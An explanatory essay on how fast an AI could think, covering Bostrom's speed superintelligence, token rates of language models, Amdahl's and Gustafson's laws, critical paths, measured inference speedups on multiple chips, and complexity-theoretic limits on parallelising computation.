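# Limits on how fast an AI can think: serial steps, memory and specialised chips

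## What it means for an AI to think faster

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that can do the same intellectual work as a human, but much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and writers on the future of AI have since argued that machines could think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. Whether they could depends on how many steps a train of thought contains, how many of those steps must wait for the one before, and how quickly a computer completes each step. Engineers can quantify all three for language models, the programs behind most of today's AI systems, which produce text a small piece at a time. Their speed matters because AI systems now do a growing share of scientific and engineering research, and how soon that research yields results depends partly on how long the systems take to think.

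### The claim

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. A speed superintelligence, the easiest to define, can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. A machine that couldn't dance would still qualify, because Bostrom is interested in abilities that matter economically or strategically.

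Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reprints, Bostrom imagines an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic roughly holds up if the emulation never rests: eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom also describes how the outside world would look to such a mind. At ten thousand times normal speed, a friend's dropped teacup would drift towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark, but the picture survives.)

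The case for such factors starts from hardware. Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. A note in the book adds that a nerve signal gives off over a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires, and concludes that a speedup of at least a millionfold is physically possible. Because neurons are slow, a brain cannot complete much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A machine with fast components could combine this parallelism with long sequences of steps.

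Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more guarded version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and explain it on the book's website in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors, the switches that make up chips, can flip billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion flips per second, it would still think 10,000 times faster than a person (1 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100).

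The 1,000 in this calculation counts only operations that must happen one after another. Extra transistors working on the same spike in parallel make the machine bigger but not slower. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the figure as a forecast of how many operations a biochemically faithful simulation would take. It covers passing on a spike but not the neuron's "decision" to fire. They would be surprised if that decision needed well over a thousand flips in a row, because biological computation tends to run many operations in parallel and few in sequence. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, another page of the If Anyone Builds It site, compares the speeds without allowing for the 1,000 operations. A neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after firing, while transistors can operate at 800 GHz, which makes them some eight hundred million times faster.

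The proposed factors run from ten thousand to the high hundreds of millions, depending on which components one compares and how much one allows for the brain's complexity. All of them are claims about what physics permits, not predictions about particular products. The best-known objection, which Erdil makes in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, is that a chip's clock rate is a poor guide to how long any useful computation takes on it.

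In Bostrom's own example, what is physically possible is already far beyond what somebody could build. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts emulations decades away, unless human-level AI arrives first and helps. It estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times real time. Those estimates don't refute the million-fold claim, which concerns far better hardware, but they make language models the more useful test case, since language models exist and people can time them.

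### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

In computing, "faster" can mean lower latency or higher throughput. Latency is the time from the start of an operation to its end. Throughput is the total work finished per second across all jobs.

Suppose a certain kind of proof takes a mathematician thirty days of nonstop thought, with each day's work building on the last. A thousand copies of an AI that thinks at the mathematician's pace could prove a thousand such theorems in thirty days, but none of the proofs would be ready sooner. One copy running a thousand times faster would finish its first proof in 43 minutes. If it worked through the theorems one by one, it would also finish all thousand in thirty days. Both arrangements have the same throughput, but the fast copy's latency, the time it takes to complete one proof, is a thousand times shorter.

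One fast copy of an AI can always replace a crowd of slower copies by doing their jobs one at a time, but the crowd can replace the fast copy only if someone finds a way to split the job into pieces that can be done at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would probably beat one person by only a little. The guide tentatively concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It considers one counterexample, that groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a single fast system might also try different approaches at different times.

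Erdil would rather measure throughput. On this view, AI cognition would arguably have become faster in an important sense if all the world's AIs were doing orders of magnitude more arithmetic per second than all the world's brains (8 billion people at perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each). Throughput is a reasonable measure of how much thinking gets done, and it may be the better measure for some questions about AI's economic effects. But it cannot distinguish Bostrom's scenario from a large number of people working at human speed. A million such people could not write one thesis in an afternoon, so the claim about speed superintelligence depends on latency.

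Parallel hardware can run a single mind as well as many separate ones. Bostrom notes that a single emulation spread across a massively parallel computer could be a speed superintelligence, provided the computer ran it fast enough. Extra chips can be used to run more conversations at once or to finish one conversation sooner, but running more conversations is much easier.

### How a language model writes

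A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one may be several. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in a large model. It then passes the vector through a series of processing stages called layers. A large model might have a hundred layers.

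Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part compares the current token with earlier ones and takes relevant information from them. The feed-forward part then transforms the resulting vector without using the other tokens. The bulk of the arithmetic in both parts is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it produces a new vector, in which each entry is a weighted sum of all the old entries. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, which it learns during training.

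The weighted sums within one multiplication are independent of each other, so thousands of circuits can compute them simultaneously. The multiplications themselves must run in order, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and within a layer the second feed-forward multiplication needs the result of the first. Erdil counts at least two multiplications in series per layer, or about 200 for a model with a hundred layers. That count already assumes an efficient design in which attention and feed-forward run in parallel.

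After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses these scores to pick one token, often with a little randomness, and adds it to the text. One complete run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it usually produces one new token. The next pass takes that token as part of its input, so it can't begin until the software has picked it. By contrast, all the tokens of a user's question exist before the model starts, so it can process them together. This is why a model can read a long document much faster than it could write one.

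Many recent models write pages of intermediate working before they answer, and most of what people call an AI's "thinking" is this text. To produce 10,000 tokens of it, a hundred-layer model performs about two million matrix multiplications one after another. A data centre can run many of these sequences at the same time, but that doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. Serial speed is therefore usually measured in tokens per second per user, the rate at which a single conversation receives new text.

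### Where the time goes

The time a model takes to produce an answer splits into three quantities:

*time to an answer = number of sequential forward passes × time per pass + time spent waiting for anything else*

The time an AI takes to finish a task is, by definition, the number of passes through the model on the critical path multiplied by the average time per pass, plus waiting time. The critical path is the longest chain in which each pass needs the result of the one before. If a system explores several lines of thought at once, only the passes on that path count. The time per pass is an average because passes tend to slow down as the text grows longer. Waiting time covers only the periods when no pass on the critical path is running, such as while a program compiles, a website responds, a person approves something or a cell culture grows.

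Erdil estimates that a matrix multiplication that makes good use of an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, takes at least about 100 microseconds. A pass with 200 of them in a row then takes about 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second. (Chips designed for fast language models have since far exceeded this speed.) Suppose a model at that speed writes 3,000 tokens to fix a fault in a program, which takes 60 seconds, and then waits 30 seconds for the program's tests to run. The whole job takes 90 seconds. Halving either the number of tokens or the time per pass would cut the total to 60 seconds. Making the passes a thousand times faster would cut it only to about 30 seconds, a threefold speedup, because the tests would take as long as before.

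Bostrom noted that a faster mind would find waiting more of a burden, and suggested that a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects and deal mainly with other fast minds. Even light would seem slow to it. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so for a mind sped up a million-fold, sending a message around the globe would take as much subjective time as a person now spends flying the same distance.

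### Human yardsticks

A machine's speed advantage over a person depends heavily on the task. According to a comment under Erdil's post, computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while a model producing 50 tokens per second wrote about twenty times faster than a quick human typist. A useful comparison of thinking speed therefore needs a human rate related to thought, and the most convenient are the rates at which people handle words.

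A person takes around 250 milliseconds to read a word, or four words a second and 240 a minute. A comfortable pace for spoken narration is 160 words a minute, and a good typist manages about 120. A model's speed in words per second is three quarters of its tokens per second, and dividing that by the human rate gives how many times faster the model is than a person. For reading, this is the same as dividing tokens per second by 5.3.

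| Tokens per second per user | Time per token | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of speaking speed | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 190 milliseconds | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 500 | 2 milliseconds | 94 | 140 | 190 |
| 5,300 | 0.19 milliseconds | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 53,000 | 19 microseconds | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 5.3 million | 0.19 microseconds | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |

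The lower rows convert the claims about speed superintelligence into figures an engineer could check. A model that matched Bostrom's emulation, which runs at ten thousand times human speed, would write 53,000 tokens per second in a single conversation. If it had a hundred layers and produced one token per pass, it would have just under a tenth of a microsecond for each of its 200 successive multiplications. At a million times reading speed, it would have about one nanosecond for each.

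These figures are all rough. Erdil describes 50 tokens per second as not too far from human reading speed, but in the table it is nine times faster. The same rate is 20 words per second in the comment about typing and 37 by the three-quarters rule. Differences of this size hardly matter when the disputed factors are ten thousand and a million, but they would matter a good deal to somebody deciding whether a model is five or ten times faster than a colleague.

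A bigger worry is that words may be the wrong thing to count. There is some reason to think they work as a rough measure for people. In the game of Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one item among about a million, and a player can think of such an item in a few seconds. That is roughly ten bits of information per second, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. Narration at 160 words a minute carries about thirteen bits per second. By this crude estimate, people don't think far faster than they talk. Still, much of human problem-solving never passes through words, so counting words would miss it. For example, a chess master can see that a position is lost, and a mechanic can hear what is wrong with an engine.

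A token is not a unit of thought for the model either. A model may write twenty words of working where a person would need one, or immediately answer a question that would take a person an hour. The speedup on a given task is the multiple from the table times the ratio of the words a person needs to the words the model needs. At 500 tokens per second a model runs at 94 times reading speed, but if it needs twenty times as many words as a person to reach the same result, the speedup is less than 5. If it needs a tenth as many, the speedup is over 900. Token rates also don't measure quality. Developers can make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, as noted in the discussion under Erdil's post, but its output will usually be worse.

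Computer chess in the 1990s is an example from the same discussion. In 1997 a program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. It was slower than a grandmaster in the sense that matters here, even though it examined individual positions far faster than any human could. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Garry Kasparov's level under tournament conditions. It examined about 200 million positions a second, against perhaps two or three for Kasparov, and won their match that year by 3½ points to 2½.

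## How much extra processors can shorten a computation

IBM made Deep Blue fast enough to face Kasparov partly by running hundreds of chess chips at once, each examining different positions. The same method works for any job that splits into independent pieces. Most jobs can be split only partly, and the part that can't be split limits how much time extra processors can save.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes an hour on one processor. Many processors could share 57 minutes (95%) of that work, but the other 3 minutes consist of steps that have to happen in order. If a thousand processors split the first part perfectly, they finish it in 3.4 seconds. The whole job then takes 3 minutes and 3.4 seconds, which is about 19.6 times faster than on one processor.

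To get the general rule, set the old running time to 1. Let *p* be the share of that time that gets faster and *s* the factor by which it does. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

With *p* = 0.95 and *s* = 1,000, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6. Raising *s* to a million increases it only to about 20, because *p*/*s* is already close to zero and the 0.05 doesn't change. The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), whether *s* comes from extra processors, a faster chip or a better program.

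| Share of time that gets faster | Speedup if that part runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 909 | 9,901 | 10,000 |

A ten-thousandfold speedup is therefore possible only if at most one ten-thousandth of the original running time is not sped up. The same formula applies to whole tasks, which is why 30 seconds of software tests limited a 90-second programming job to a threefold speedup.

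The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967), *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, contained no equations. Amdahl was responding to claims that single computers had reached their limit and that further progress required connecting many of them. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in everyday computer use were for "data management housekeeping", and that this share had barely changed in ten years. A machine built for a single purpose might halve the share, but cutting it to a third seemed highly improbable. Because housekeeping appeared to be sequential, parallel machines could be at most five to seven times faster (1 divided by 20% is 5, and 1 divided by 13% is 7.5). Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed would be wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly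 as much.

### Gustafson's reply

This argument contributed to two decades of scepticism about machines with many processors. Denning recounts in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) that Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 in 1986 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if serial steps take up less than half a percent of the program's running time on one processor.

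Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories soon reported far larger gains on a machine with 1,024 processors. They simulated a beam under stress, waves passing a set of baffles, and an unstable fluid flow. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for these programs, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200.

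The explanation is that Gustafson measured something else. People with a bigger machine seldom run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or simulate more time steps, until the program again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. On this view it is most realistic to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant". The serial parts, such as loading the program, barely grow with the problem. So let *q* be the serial share of the running time on a parallel machine with *P* processors. A single processor would need *q* for the serial part and *P* times as long as the parallel machine for the rest:

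*scaled speedup = q + (1 − q) × P*

In the one-hour example, a user with a thousand processors would keep the 3 serial minutes and enlarge the parallel part until it again took 57 minutes. One processor would need 950 hours for the enlarged job, so the scaled speedup is 950, although the user still waits an hour.

The two formulas are consistent, and *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that they are identical. They use different meanings of "serial share": Gustafson's is a share of the running time on the parallel machine, and Amdahl's is a share of the running time on a single processor. The three serial minutes are 5% of the hour on the parallel machine, but only about 0.005% of the 950 hours on a single processor. With 0.005% as the serial share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 950.

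The Sandia group also measured speedup with the problem size held fixed. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) reports that 1,024 processors were then 502 to 637 times as fast as one. These speedups are well above Karp's limit but only about half the scaled figure, and Denning points out that Amdahl's law still constrains them. Amdahl's formula implies that everything that failed to speed up, including communication between processors, amounted to about 0.06 to 0.1% of the single-processor time.

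Speed superintelligence requires fixed-size speedup, which means finishing the same task in less time. With a thousand times as many processors, an AI could use Gustafson's approach to read a thousand times as many papers in an hour, but a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before would take just as long.

### Work and critical path

Amdahl's formula treats a job as two blocks, one strictly serial and the other perfectly divisible. Most real computations are more tangled than that. Computer scientists describe them with a dependency graph, which has a dot for every operation and an arrow from each operation to the ones that need its result. Two numbers summarise the graph, if every operation takes one unit of time:

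- The work, T<sub>1</sub>, is the total number of operations. It is how long one processor would take.
- The critical path, T<sub>∞</sub>, is the number of operations on the longest chain of arrows. It is how long the job would take with unlimited processors.

With *P* processors, the running time T<sub>P</sub> cannot be less than T<sub>1</sub>/P, because *P* processors complete at most *P* operations per step. Nor can it be less than T<sub>∞</sub>, since nobody can run a chain of dependent operations out of order. Therefore

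*T<sub>P</sub> ≥ max(T<sub>1</sub>/P, T<sub>∞</sub>)*

There is also a guarantee in the other direction. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved that some schedule always achieves

*T<sub>P</sub> ≤ (T<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>∞</sub>)/P + T<sub>∞</sub>*

The proof starts from the computation as it would run with unlimited processors, in T<sub>∞</sub> steps. If one of those steps contains *w* operations, *P* processors complete it in *w*/*P* units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most (*w* + *P* − 1)/*P*. Adding this up over all the steps gives the bound.

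A good schedule is also easy to find. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) prove almost the same bound, T<sub>1</sub>/P + T<sub>∞</sub>, for any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready. A step that keeps all the processors busy completes *P* operations, so there can be at most T<sub>1</sub>/P such steps. Any other step runs every operation that is ready, which shortens the remaining critical path by one operation, so there can be at most T<sub>∞</sub> of these. Neither term can exceed the best possible running time, so the scheduler takes at most twice the optimum.

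Adding up 1,024 numbers takes one processor 1,023 additions. With enough processors, the first round adds the numbers in pairs and leaves 512 subtotals, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves the answer. The work is 1,023 additions and the critical path is 10. According to a University of Washington handout (2022), processors beyond half the count of numbers give no further help. Here that limit is 512, because the first round has only 512 additions.

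In a recurrence, a rule turns each number into the next one. If each application of the rule is one operation that needs the previous result, the work and the critical path for 1,024 applications are both 1,024 operations.

| Processors | Lower bound for the sum | Brent's upper bound | Steps the pairing method takes | Steps for the recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
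| 32 | 32 | 42 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 512 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

The sum and the recurrence take almost the same amount of arithmetic, but a million processors make the sum a hundred times faster without speeding up the recurrence at all.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A language model resembles the sum when it reads and the recurrence when it writes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated critical paths for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They broke each layer down into operations on one or two numbers and added up long lists in rounds, as in the example above. For the version with 27 billion weights, one forward pass over a text of *n* tokens takes at most 11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> *n* dependent steps. That is about 11,500 for a thousand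 tokens and 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps. (These are upper limits, because a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might be shorter.)

The total work is far larger, at about 54 billion operations per token for this model. This estimate uses the rule in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) that a model performs about two operations per weight for each token. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which add little for short texts. Dividing 54 billion by the 11,500 serial steps gives an average of almost 5 million operations that could run at the same time, even in a pass for a single token.

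Reading a thousand tokens in one pass takes 54 trillion operations, but the critical path is still only about 11,500 steps long. Writing a thousand tokens takes roughly as many operations but requires a thousand successive passes, so the critical path grows to about 11.5 million steps.

Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode, and adding chips affects the two differently. Yang and colleagues timed Meta's Llama 3 405B on a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Eight H100 chips read it in 42 seconds. Thirty-two chips took 11 seconds, close to the ideal fourfold gain, but the time per written token rose from 46 to 71 milliseconds. The larger system therefore read almost 12,000 tokens per second and wrote 14. Dividing up the model in a different way reduced the time per written token to 40 milliseconds on sixteen chips, but it rose to 47 on thirty-two.

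Smaller models behave similarly. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *ConfluxServe*, ran Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on one H100 and then on eight. The eight chips read a long prompt about 7.4 times faster than one chip, but wrote only 3.1 or 1.3 times faster, depending on how the researchers split the work. Extra chips speed up reading only when the prompt is long enough. In a chat test with short prompts, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that a second chip cut the reading time only from 46.1 to 44.4 milliseconds and raised the time per written token from 45 to about 54 milliseconds.

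Brent's proof leaves out the time it takes to fetch data and pass it between processors. On real hardware, chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results within every layer, and those exchanges are also on the critical path. When a pass handles only one new token per conversation, each chip has so little arithmetic to do that the exchanges can take more time than the extra chips save. The critical path of the arithmetic cannot explain why writing slows down, since a single pass contains millions of operations that could run at the same time.

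### How fixed is the serial part?

Amdahl started from a serial share of 40% because the figure had been stable for a decade. Twenty years later, the Sandia programs had serial shares below 1%. The serial share depends on the program and the machine, and programmers can often reduce it. For instance, sending a program to 1,024 processors one at a time would take over a thousand transfers. At Sandia, processors that had received the program passed it on to their neighbours, so all of them had it after ten rounds.

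Extra processors may shorten even a recurrence. Suppose that each step multiplies the current number by some *a* and adds some *b*, with different values at every step. Done in order, 1,024 steps take 2,048 dependent operations. But two consecutive steps can be merged into one step of the same form. Multiplying by *a*<sub>1</sub> and adding *b*<sub>1</sub>, then multiplying by *a*<sub>2</sub> and adding *b*<sub>2</sub>, is the same as multiplying by *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> and adding *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>. Processors can therefore merge the steps in pairs before they have the starting number, then merge the results in pairs, until one step remains after ten rounds. This reduces the critical path to 22 operations but increases the total number of operations by half, to about 3,070.

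Brent showed that this kind of rearrangement lets *P* processors evaluate any expression built from *n* variables by addition, multiplication and division, however deeply nested its brackets, in at most 4 log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*P* steps. With unlimited processors, an expression with 1,024 variables takes at most 40 steps. If the expression includes division, the rearranged version can magnify rounding errors.

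The merging trick doesn't work if each step squares the number, because the degree of the merged formula doubles with each step, and after 1,024 steps the formula would be far too large to write down. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems have no short critical path.

Writing one token at a time is a choice of algorithm. Google's DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens and revises them all together, usually in 12 to 16 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the critical path of one pass through the corresponding ordinary model at no more than 21,235 steps, or 5.4 million for 256 tokens. The paper's figures imply that DiffusionGemma needs about 200,000 steps for the same number of tokens, about 27 times fewer. However, the two models are different, and a shorter chain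 of steps doesn't guarantee equally good answers.

Engineers can also keep the same chain of serial steps and make each step faster. In the one-hour job, with a thousand processors sharing the parallel work, the 3 serial minutes make up 98% of the running time. Another thousand processors would save less than two seconds, whereas doubling the speed of the serial steps would save a minute and a half. Making those steps ten times faster would raise the total speedup from 19.6 to 168. Amdahl recommended this approach in 1967. He conceded that it was hard to foresee how designers would get past the bottlenecks of a sequential computer, but noted that they had overcome each one so far.

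## Problems that must be solved one step at a time

The merging trick fails for repeated squaring, but another trick might work. Proving that a problem needs a long critical path requires ruling out every algorithm with a shorter one, including algorithms nobody has thought of. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or processors they require, comes close to doing this for a long list of problems, but its conclusions rest on one unproved assumption.

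### P, NC and threshold circuits

The theory describes how the time and the number of processors needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, *n*. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of log *n*. Adding up a list of numbers is in NC, since processors working in parallel can add a million numbers in only 20 rounds. Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor could do the work of all the processors in turn.

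Researchers often describe a parallel computation as a circuit of logic gates. The depth of the circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the critical path. A threshold circuit contains AND, OR and NOT gates as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs. A problem is in TC<sup>*i*</sup> if threshold circuits with polynomially many gates can solve it at a depth proportional to (log *n*)<sup>*i*</sup>. In TC<sup>0</sup>, only the width of the circuit grows with the length of the input, and the depth stays constant. Together these classes make up TC, which is the same class as NC.

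| Type of problem | Depth is proportional to | Effect on depth of going from 1,000 inputs to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| TC<sup>0</sup> | a constant | none |
| TC<sup>1</sup> | log *n* | doubles |
| TC<sup>2</sup> | (log *n*)<sup>2</sup> | quadruples |
| One dependent step per input | *n* | 1,000 times deeper |

Some problems in P are P-complete, which means that any other problem in P can be quickly translated, in parallel, into each of them. A fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel algorithm for every problem in P.

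The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output from its diagram and inputs. It is P-complete because a programmer can unroll any polynomial-time program into a circuit of polynomial size. The obvious method is to order the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it, then evaluate them in turn. Processors can evaluate gates at the same level together, so the difficulty comes from circuits that get deeper as they get larger, rather than from wide, shallow ones.

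Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1. A 1 stays a 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1s. These two rules are enough to carry out any computation, and predicting a cell's value many updates ahead is P-complete.

To find the value of one cell after 1,000 rows, a program has to compute about a million earlier values. Processors can share the work within each row, which reduces the time to 1,000 rounds. They could also jump ten rows at a time by using a table with about 2 million entries, because a cell's value depends on 21 cells ten rows earlier. But every extra row makes the table four times larger, and a table for jumping 1,000 rows would need 2<sup>2001</sup> entries. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up a P-complete problem a great deal, but if P and NC differ, it can't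 solve the problem in polylogarithmic time with a polynomial number of processors.

### An unproved assumption

If P and NC were the same class, every problem in P would have a fast parallel algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026, even though AI systems settled many old questions in the field that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about approximation, but no proof that P and NC differ.

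In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary logic circuits. It doesn't rule out circuits of depth (log *n*)<sup>2</sup> even for counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which theorists believe is far harder than anything in P. Ruling out such circuits for a problem in P would be at least as difficult.

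P versus NP, a separate question that is also open, asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that there are no good approaches to it, because a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. A proof that P ≠ NC faces a similar obstacle.

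Widely used assumptions in this field can turn out to be wrong. The exponential-time hypothesis of 1999 was that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other results from it by the time OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

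### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in the complexity class TC and inherently serial if it isn't. They compare the two kinds to easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra players don't help much even if the total work is the same. Their serial scaling hypothesis is that many important tasks for AI are inherently serial, and that AI will improve at them only by performing more steps in sequence. They name four families of such problems: cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

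Rule 110 is the model case for cellular automata, and a similar argument applies to many-body mechanics, which means predicting the positions of interacting particles. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that ideal billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation. A method that could skip ahead in every such system could therefore skip ahead in any program. The argument does not apply to every physical system. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a single planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years without simulating the years in between.

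Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. Computing the next frame takes little work if a model keeps track of every object in the scene, but if it has lost track of an object behind a wall, it has to reconstruct the object's motion step by step from when it was last visible.

For mathematical questions, they point out that a grade-school word problem is a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones. This resembles the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is also P-complete. This is the weakest of the four arguments, because a word problem that uses each intermediate result only once amounts to a single expression with brackets, and by Brent's theorem, processors can evaluate any such expression in a number of steps proportional to log *n*. The hard cases reuse their intermediate results many times, as repeated squaring does.

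The argument about sequential decisions includes a new theorem about a game played on circuits with alternating layers of AND and OR gates. The player sees one such circuit and a simple chain of *k* gates that all output 1. On the first move, the player picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, which removes the other from the game. The player then picks further gates, one per turn. The final reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked, or zero if any picked gate outputs 0. To make a good first move, the player has to judge whether the circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1 is deeper than *k*. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating the depth of that gate to within a constant factor is P-complete.

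If P ≠ NC, then for every fast parallel decision rule and every fraction, however small, there is a game in which the rule earns less than that fraction of the best possible reward. A fast parallel rule that always earned at least some fixed fraction could be run against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at the same time. The length at which it started choosing the chain would give an estimate of the circuit's depth. This would solve a P-complete problem quickly in parallel, which is impossible if P ≠ NC.

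The game is artificial, but Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid. A network with 8 layers of 256 units each outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units each.

### What one pass through a transformer can do

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> in one forward pass. The proof assumes that the number of digits the model uses in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. A longer text gives every layer more tokens to process, but it doesn't add any layers. (Gemma 3's critical path grows by 20 steps with each doubling of the text because that count allowed only two numbers per operation. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs.)

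The true limit is probably tighter. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal believe some problems in TC<sup>0</sup> also can't be solved in a single pass. Transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

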